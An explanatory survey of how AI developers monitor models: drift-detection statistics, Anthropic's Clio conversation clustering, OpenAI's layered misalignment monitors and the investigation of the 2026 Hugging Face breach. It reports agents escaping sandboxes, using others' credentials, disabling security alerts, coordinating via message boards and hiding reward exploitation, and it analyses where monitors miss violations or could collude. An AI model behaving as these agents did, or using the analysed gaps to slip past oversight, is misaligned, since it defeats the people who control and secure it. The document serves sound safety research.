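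*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that doesn't require a known rate. The test sends each prompt to the original and current models, scores both replies from 0 to 1, and uses a small neural network to bet on how the scores will differ. Correct bets increase a running total, and the test reports a change when the total reaches 20.

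The researchers used the test to detect changes in the toxicity of three small models after training away their safeguards. It detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 replies, and larger changes needed fewer replies. When they compared each model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. The tester can set a tolerance so that small shifts don't raise an alarm. But the test can miss a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger, because ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

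In the simple version, the score is a running total that tends to shrink during a long period without change, so a later rise takes longer to show. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents this by never letting the total fall below its starting point. Chauvin and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement to their monitoring.

For rounds of 100 probes and the same two rates, the tester adds the number of unsafe replies to the total, subtracts 3.28, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The 3.28 comes from the same multipliers and lies between the two unsafe replies expected at the normal rate and the five expected at the higher one. An alarm threshold of 5.9 keeps false alarms at least 260 rounds apart on average, or ten years of fortnightly checks. In this invented example, the rate rises to 5% just before round 4:

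| Round | Unsafe replies out of 100 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.44 |
| 6 | 5 | 6.16 (alarm) |

None of the last three rounds would look alarming if compared only with round 1. The drawback is delay. At 5%, the total rises by 1.72 a round on average, so an alarm usually takes about four rounds, or two months. More probes per round would shorten the delay.

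### What a fixed set of probes can miss

Test prompts become less useful with age, particularly once they are public. Chen and colleagues published theirs so that others could repeat the work, which also made them available as training data. A model may then handle the old prompts well without having become safer in general. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. If results improve only on the permanent set, the model may have learned those prompts. But if results get worse on the fresh set, the new prompts may be harder, so it helps to replace only part of the fresh set at a time.

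The tester may also get a different version of the model from the one other users get. Chauvin and colleagues note that bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded some of Claude's replies and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a similar fault raised the unsafe rate from 2% to 5% in a random 16% of requests, the overall rate would be 2.48%, and detecting the rise would take about 15,000 probes per round. If the fault instead affected 16% of accounts, a tester with one account would have an 84% chance of never seeing it. A provider could also recognise the probes and answer them with an unchanged model.

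Even a real change may be harmless or an improvement. One of the 37 suspected changes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, which suggests a minor correction to the software that turns numbers into words. GPT-4's drop from 21 direct answers to 5 was a large change, but a welcome one for security. Testers can use an alarm to choose which replies to read, but someone still has to decide whether those replies break a rule or put a user at risk.

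## Anthropic's Clio: summarising user conversations without people reading them

Users' conversations are a model provider's best evidence of how its assistant behaves. They can contain medical details or a company's plans, so staff should not read them freely. Users also send millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read, and some of the content is distressing.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method for summarising user conversations without people reading them. Claude, the company's model, reads a sample of conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of groups of similar ones. Anthropic compares the result to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who they are.

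### From conversations to clusters

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called "facets", such as its language, number of turns or what the user wanted. Ordinary software counts the turns, and a small Claude model answers the questions that require reading. The model writes at most two sentences for open-ended questions. The first privacy protection is an instruction to the model to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns.

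Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats. The aim is to minimise

Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where eᵢ is the embedding of summary i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster. The second protection is a minimum size. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts, since one busy user could otherwise fill a cluster alone.

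A larger Claude model names and describes each remaining cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The third protection is that this model is again instructed to leave out private information. The fourth is that Claude rates every name and description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes clusters that score too low.

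Finally, Clio arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to specific clusters. This step uses the clusters' names and descriptions, not the conversations.

In one published example from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations, a player asks why their crew in Jailbreak, a Roblox game, would want ranked matches while the top crews are online. Claude's summary names the game, despite the ban on proper nouns. The name disappears only when Clio groups the conversation into a cluster called "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". The slip was harmless, but it shows why Clio needs more than one protection.

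Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test whether Clio could recover known topics, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set covering 18 harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material.

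This was easier than discovering topics, because Clio received the correct headings and only had to sort its clusters under them. When it generated its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions under a heading that also covered technology problems.

People also checked Clio's results on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the requests.

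Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that these accuracy figures apply only to conversation topics. The team had not validated questions that require Claude to judge how the assistant behaved, which matter most for security behaviour. The closest check was of a facet that scores how concerning each conversation is, from 1 to 5. Claude's scores and people's scores for the same 200 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order.

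For the privacy audit, Claude rated material from 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Its ratings had been 98% accurate on a test set of 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

The audit found no leaks in the clusters, but 5,000 conversations would make only about 50 clusters at 100 conversations each, the figure in the paper's cost estimate. Finding no leak in 50 clusters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A table in the paper gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which would lower this limit to about 1%. Claude also wrote the descriptions it was auditing, so it may have overlooked the same kind of detail twice. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be correlated.

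### Coordinated accounts and classifier errors

When Anthropic uses Clio for security, it removes two of the four protections: the minimum cluster size and the check of the descriptions for private details. It also lets authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, a few designated employees may read the conversations in it.

In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be working together, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster came from accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. A third investigation found people reselling access to Claude. Several of these groups varied their wording enough to evade software that looks for matching text, but Clio could still group their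 conversations because it compares meanings.

Anthropic also used Clio when it did not know what to look for. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations related to politics or voting, and Clio clustered them. Most of the activity Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy prohibits.

Clio can also help to find the violations that other tools miss. Anthropic already used classifiers, models that flag particular kinds of harmful conversation. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations and compared, for each cluster, the average concern score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the clusters where the two disagreed pointed to possible errors:

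- The classifiers flagged harmless requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.
- They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.
- They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

The comparison uses Claude's concern score as ground truth, although that score also comes from a model and may be wrong. It can show where the two automated systems disagree, but not violations that both miss. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got what they wanted, because Claude may have refused.

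### What aggregation hides

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If five conversations in a cluster of 1,000 have a concern score of 5 and the rest have a score of 1, the average is 1.02, and an analyst who sorts clusters by average score would pass over that cluster. K-means also puts every conversation in some cluster, so an outlier usually ends up under a label that describes its neighbours.

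A rare pattern can also fall below the minimum cluster size. Dropping the minimum in security runs only partly helps, because Clio works from samples. If a run includes one conversation in 100, a campaign of 200 conversations contributes about two, which are unlikely to form their own cluster. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because attackers could use it to work out how much activity would go undetected.

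An attack spread over many accounts is visible if the accounts make similar requests, as the keyword accounts did. The attack is much harder to see when each account asks for a different part of it. One account might ask for a login page, another for a bulk-email script and a third for a polite message from a bank. Clio would probably file these requests under web design, programming and business writing, so no cluster would contain the whole attack.

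Anthropic built a second tool to examine individual users more closely. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described the tool in February 2025. It monitors a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A single request to click a button may not show whether the user is testing software or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

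The tool therefore works in two stages. A model first reduces each interaction, which may include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites interactions so that a reviewer can check the originals. Reviewers also read a random sample, in case the citations are misleading.

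People rated 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough to do so. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its written list of harms had not specifically covered. It does not try to anonymise users, and the summaries have the same access restrictions as the original data. It usually works on one user at a time, so it would probably miss an attack divided among accounts.

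### The surveillance objection

A company is arguably conducting surveillance if it has a model read its users' conversations, score how concerning they are and trace the results to accounts, even if no employee reads most of the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants.

The researchers reply mainly by pointing to Anthropic's openness. The company published Clio's design and prompts, and shared findings that could help its competitors. It also consulted civil society groups on issues including privacy and government access to data. The researchers add that Clio keeps summaries rather than full conversations where it can, does not support analysis by location, and never triggers a ban by itself. They also argue that clustering tools were already widespread, so the question is whether this use of them is justified.

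The reply is more convincing for research than for security. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes automatic anonymisation when the company uses Clio for research or to study its products in aggregate. When it uses Clio for security, users depend mainly on Anthropic's internal access controls, which they can't inspect.

Before Clio, classifiers already scanned conversations, and staff could read the flagged ones. Clio adds a way to examine conversations that no classifier flagged. This is its main security benefit, and also what users have most reason to object to.

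Clio excludes certain organisations with zero-data-retention agreements, even from security runs. This better protects their privacy, but it also means Anthropic knows less about how they use Claude.

### Agent sessions and outside researchers

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and applied it to agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions through the company's coding agent Claude Code and its public API. In another study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

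In 2026 the company also let outsiders design studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations, and METR's came from Claude Code. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and Anthropic's staff reviewed each cluster before sharing it. The staff altered or removed fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study, including those that described how users had got around safeguards. Clusters that revealed misuse also went to Anthropic's security staff.

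The pilot showed that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, which nobody can check against the original conversations. The partners practised on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them.

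The appendix also warns that Claude tends to find fault when asked to look for it. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour descriptions of harm to make real problems stand out, so a cluster's name can sound worse than the typical conversation in it.

Cluster sizes are a poor measure of how common a problem is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and Claude assigns each conversation to only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A larger cluster therefore doesn't necessarily mean that misuse has increased. Anthropic recommends measuring frequency with fixed categories and using clusters to understand what those categories contain.

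### Can the summaries identify someone?

For the pilot, Anthropic gave the finished clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which should improve privacy but will hide more of the rare patterns from researchers.

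Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a stronger attacker, who can add conversations to the data before Clio processes it. Using their own copy of Clio and fictional patients, they tried to learn each patient's illness from the cluster descriptions. When the test used Claude models and 1,000 other conversations, and the attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, their best attack identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing without Clio. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, a more cautious version gave an answer for only 2% of patients, but those answers were all correct.

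Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The Imperial audit can't settle the dispute, because its testers received finished clusters and could not plant conversations. The risk to an average user is probably very small, but it depends on how hard the attack is to carry out, and no mathematical guarantee limits it.

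Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer such a guarantee, called differential privacy. (Kairouz is an author of both papers.) It limits how much one conversation can affect the results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the program, x and x′ are datasets that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible results. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, including a conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

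Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the cluster centres and sizes. It then takes at most five keywords per conversation from a fixed list and adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the most common keywords, so it cannot leak the conversations themselves.

Differential privacy prevents any single conversation, dangerous or innocent, from noticeably changing the results, so the results can't reliably reveal a single serious violation. It therefore suits published statistics, but finding individual violations requires access to more identifiable records.

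## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Anthropic has to protect its users' privacy when it examines their conversations. A developer is freer to record whole trajectories from the agents its own staff use and to let people read them. OpenAI also has a strong reason to do so, since some of its research agents have substantial access to the company's tools, computing power and internal systems.

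OpenAI described one monitoring system in March 2026 and a much larger one in October. Almost all the published results come from the company itself.

### The March system

The first system monitored coding agents. After each session, an AI judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and reasoning, and rated anything suspicious by severity. The more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes.

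IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were provoking misbehaviour to test the agents. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious problems such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues a hidden aim.

If "tens of millions" of sessions means 20 million, 1,000 alerts would be one per 20,000 sessions. The alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read them all. The lack of top-level alerts shows only that the judge never gave that rating.

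OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups. Even 0.1% of 20 million sessions is 20,000, and unusual setups may not have the same rate of problems as ordinary ones.

The agents' misbehaviour included trying to upload files to the public internet and calling other versions of themselves to get around restrictions. In one case, something kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of requests, the agent began writing messages that told the "user" to delete its login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers thought the agent was trying to stop the requests. OpenAI generally found its agents too eager to finish a task, especially when the user's request accidentally encouraged them to work around a restriction. It had seen no evidence that they had aims beyond the task.

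### Comparing the monitor with employees' reports

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that they had not. This sounds like a recall of 100%, but it covers only the cases that somebody noticed. Suppose there were really 200 violations:

| | Monitor flagged | Monitor missed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees reported | 40 | 0 |
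| Employees did not report | 80 | 80 |

The monitor caught all 40 reported cases, but its recall is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

Statisticians sometimes use two overlapping lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. This method, called capture-recapture, estimates the total number of cases by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap. Here it gives 120 × 40 / 40 = 120 violations, which would mean the monitor missed none. The estimate is wrong because the method assumes that the two lists are independent. Employees and monitors probably both notice obvious problems, such as a deleted folder, and both have more trouble with subtle ones.

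The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported only ten incidents, a monitor that catches 74% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten. Comparing the monitor's results with employee reports is a useful minimum check, since a monitor that missed incidents its users could see would be clearly faulty.

One reader of OpenAI's announcement called employee reports a low bar and asked how the company had tested the monitor against deliberate attacks. An OpenAI researcher replied that an agent would have to come up with the attack itself, and that the monitor should notice the planning because current models' reasoning is easy to read. He added that testing the monitor with attacks was a high priority.

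### What internal use revealed in July

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model sometimes got around its instructions and restrictions to complete a task. OpenAI found this behaviour by monitoring internal use of the model, after its tests before deployment had missed it. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry, about two months before the disclosure. OpenAI took the model offline while it built new safeguards.

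OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives reasons why test results can differ from behaviour in real use. A fixed set of tests mostly covers failures that the company already knows about. A model may also recognise a test and behave better or worse as a result. In one OpenAI study, the models that reasoned most about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

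Real work also produces misunderstandings that a test designer might not think of. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include the security alerts and switched them off.

OpenAI tries to recreate such situations in its tests by having a new model continue recorded work from the same point while a second model imitates the tools' responses. Errors in the imitation can reveal that the task is artificial. For failures too rare to appear in ordinary use, the company gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for conditions that provoke them. These agents found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

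In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for taking the July model offline and publishing the details. But he rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get around restrictions, because he expects them to get better at it. His objection is mainly to relying on monitoring instead of correcting the model, though in this case monitoring showed that the model needed correcting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents monitoring as one of several safeguards, along with alignment, sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and controls that block actions.

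### From August to October

The Hugging Face breach, also in July, exposed the simpler weakness that a monitor, however accurate, can't flag sessions it doesn't receive. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the breach began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors.

In August, OpenAI required monitoring for a wider range of work, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. The rule covered evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, whenever they involved tools and a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

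By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time. It also monitored all internal traffic from its coding agent Codex and most work by models it considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) divides the automated part of the system into four layers, numbered 0 to 3, which are followed by human response. Layer 0 uses little computing power on each piece of activity, and the later layers use more on fewer cases.

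### Layer 0: activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. To build one, developers collect activations from examples of the behaviour they want to detect and from ordinary work, then train the probe to tell them apart. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

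score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training sets the weights and the constant b. With three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1 and the score is 0.73. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but the calculation adds little compute because the model already produces the activations. A probe may also detect something that doesn't appear in the model's text.

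OpenAI set its flagging threshold to catch as many problems as possible, accepting more false alarms. It is still assessing whether its monitors can recognise kinds of misalignment it has not seen before.

Internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models skip this layer and go straight to Layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which may mean that the probes would flag too many long sessions. The August system checked every token. If a probe wrongly flagged one token in 100,000 at random, a 100,000-token session would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and the screening would save little work.

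### Layers 1 to 3: the reviewer and the investigators

Layer 1 is an AI judge that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. The judge has the same context the agent had when it acted, which helps it assess whether the agent had reason to think an action was allowed. But a model's context window limits how much text it can handle at once, so in a long session that context may no longer include the original permission.

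If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent in Layer 2 can read the available transcripts from all the monitored agent's context windows and reconstruct what happened. It can also run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. If the agent was being evaluated, the investigator can look up the purpose of the evaluation, since a cybersecurity test may require the agent to break into a practice server.

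OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that may need immediate action, such as an agent escaping its sandbox. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves further research even if it poses no immediate danger.

Layer 3 is a further automated investigation for sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, system measurements and records of earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Alignment reviewers compare reports from different cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. For work that skips Layer 3, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

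Suppose a Codex agent finds a colleague's password in a log file and uses it to open a database. The session goes directly to Layer 1, where the reviewer flags the use of the password. The Layer 2 investigator searches the earlier transcripts for permission and finds none. Layer 3 then checks the network logs to see whether the agent copied any data. By the time a responder gets the alert, much of the evidence is already in one place. Practitioners in NIST's workshops had complained that they lacked such connected records.

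Each extra layer can remove false alarms, but it can also dismiss real violations. If the probes catch 95% of violations and the next two layers each recognise 90% of those they receive, the three catch 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%. Later layers cannot recover a violation that an earlier layer cleared, because they never receive it.

### The random 5% of cleared activity

OpenAI sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, to find out what they miss. Each missed violation has a one in 20 chance of being in this sample, so the probes probably cleared about 20 times as many violations as the sample reveals. Three violations in the sample would suggest about 60 in all, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 12 to 175.

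The sample may also contain no missed violations. If the probes had missed N violations, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be 0.95ᴺ. This drops to 5% when N is about 58, so if the sample contains none, the 95% upper bound is roughly 60 missed violations.

The limit is a number of violations, not a percentage, so it stays at about 60 however much activity the probes cleared. GPTracker's limit was more than 18,000 because it sampled only 120 unflagged listings. Reading a 5% sample (about 37,600 listings) and finding no misuse would have lowered that limit to about 60.

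All this assumes that Layer 1 recognises the violations it receives. If it catches only half, the estimate doubles to 40m, and the upper bound after finding none rises to about 120. If it can't recognise a certain kind of violation at all, a larger sample won't help. To measure how much Layer 1 misses, people would have to read some of the activity it cleared. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks on the system, and these could provide that measurement if they include cleared activity.

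The random sample measures how well the probes work but does little to stop individual incidents, because 19 out of 20 violations the probes miss still go through. It also takes up much of the reviewer's time. If the probes flagged 2% of activity, the sample would add 4.9%, so about 70% of the activity sent to Layer 1 would have been chosen at random.

### How long a warning takes

For internal Codex traffic and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, Layer 1 checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window. A turn can include many actions, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit.

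Where OpenAI has enabled paging, high-priority security alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert. With checks every 30 minutes, a person would usually hear of a serious incident within about 45 minutes, plus the time the reviewer takes to read the record. Under the August rules, responders then had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false, or they had to pause the activity. Some critical alerts can now pause the activity automatically.

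Forty-five minutes is quick for a human response, but an agent can do a lot in that time. The agent that Hossain and colleagues tested with a ClawHub skill scheduled ten recurring jobs in 29 seconds. The monitoring can therefore limit the damage, but only a control that blocks the action can prevent the first harmful step.

OpenAI doesn't make training wait for the monitors to finish. It also leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour, and keeps the example in training. If a flag lowered the reward, the model could learn to hide its misconduct instead of stopping it. The company says it has seen agents continue to exploit their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. But leaving the reward unchanged means training may reinforce misconduct that earned a high reward, which OpenAI then has to correct in some other way. It tracks how often the monitors flag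 a model during training, and uses this to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

OpenAI has also adapted the system for some customers who use its most capable models. Where the product allows it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what happened, and enterprise customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI does not routinely send these customers' flagged cases to its own reviewers. This gives customers more privacy, but the person judging an alert may know much less about the model than OpenAI's staff do.

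### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the October system by replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after the agents first left the sandbox. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

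The result is encouraging but limited. OpenAI strengthened the system after the incident and knew what the agents had done, so the replay doesn't show how well the system would detect something unfamiliar. Because the monitors had been off in July, the replay also can't separate the benefit of the new design from the benefit of switching monitoring on, and the March system might have raised an alarm too. Nor can a replay show whether people would have understood the alert and acted in time. As Diario TI points out, OpenAI ran the test itself, and no independent validation has appeared.

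A real case in September is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. During a training run, a model used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it improved their isolation.

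These two successful detections don't show how many violations the system missed or how many of its alerts were false. Besides replaying incidents, OpenAI says it uses simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Simulated attacks can measure recall, the share of attacks the system detects, because the testers know how many there were. However, the result applies only to the kinds of attack they thought of.

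OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. It also warns that internal use reflects how its own researchers work, so the findings may not apply elsewhere. Even a fall in the number of flags would be hard to interpret, because users, tasks and settings change along with the models.

### Similar models judging each other

Critics of the March system objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor agents built on the same or similar models. They argued that if the model began to scheme, it might not report its own copies.

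OpenAI's researcher agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it. He still thought OpenAI should rely mainly on the most powerful models, and said that it checked every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older ones. He also argued that most of the misalignment OpenAI had seen came from an excessive focus on finishing the task, or appearing to, which makes a monitor unlikely to protect another agent.

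The last argument is partly circular, because much of the evidence about what kind of misalignment exists comes from the monitors. The argument is stronger where people found the misalignment independently of the monitors or provoked it on purpose.

Two similar models can also fail together without colluding. If they learned from much the same data, they may misread a situation in the same way. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, only 1% of violations will get past both, but if the second monitor misses half of what the first missed, 5% will. Adding older models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one may make the same mistakes.

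The October system draws on more varied evidence. The probes read activations instead of text, and Layer 3 can check an agent's account of its actions against network logs. But the system uses those logs only after an AI judge has flagged the case, and the probes don't cover internal Codex traffic. Detecting misconduct in that traffic still depends heavily on whether one language model recognises it in another.

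## The investigations after the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were off, so people had to go through a very large record afterwards to work out what the agents had done.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the breach, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day and examined how the agents had reasoned and worked together. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it jointly.

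### Where the agents were running

None of the agents behind the breach were serving customers. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The public can use Sol, but these copies ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's technical report also covers earlier and later incidents, all of them in training or tests:

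| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left notes for each other, reached the internet and used strangers' exposed logins | Training |
| 26 June–4 July | Took administrator control of an internal store of software packages | Test |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Test |
| 19 July | Gained wide access to OpenAI's own research systems | Test |

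OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders found that agents in a test were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A second alert followed on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store. Responders discovered the administrator access, took the store offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

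According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. At least two correct alerts therefore reached people before the breach, and neither led them to stop the tests permanently.

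Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, after another internal alert.

### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They had planned only the first visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

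OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and together they made up about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not search the company's systems themselves, or question or test the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

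The outside team's agreement with OpenAI limited it to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the team's data came from 7–13 July. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the earlier alerts, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. The history of missed warnings is therefore OpenAI's account, which the team did not check. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's July disclosure of the breach, CrowdStrike's job was to help confirm what the agents had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and how they had affected other companies.

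OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the other passages they used. They state that, apart from this limit on quotations, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so.

The first set of transcripts would have given Wijk and colleagues a poor picture of the attack. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether these were enough, Wijk and colleagues took random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. For 15 messages about the attack, they could find only three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and found the agents behind 25% of them.

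OpenAI then supplied every transcript it could find that mentioned the message board, 1,196 in all. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged set. One failure in 100 is compatible with up to about 5% of the messages coming from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence. This was a large improvement, and it came from a check that an investigator can run without access to the whole archive. (AI agents did the tracing, however, so it was not free of the problems described below.)

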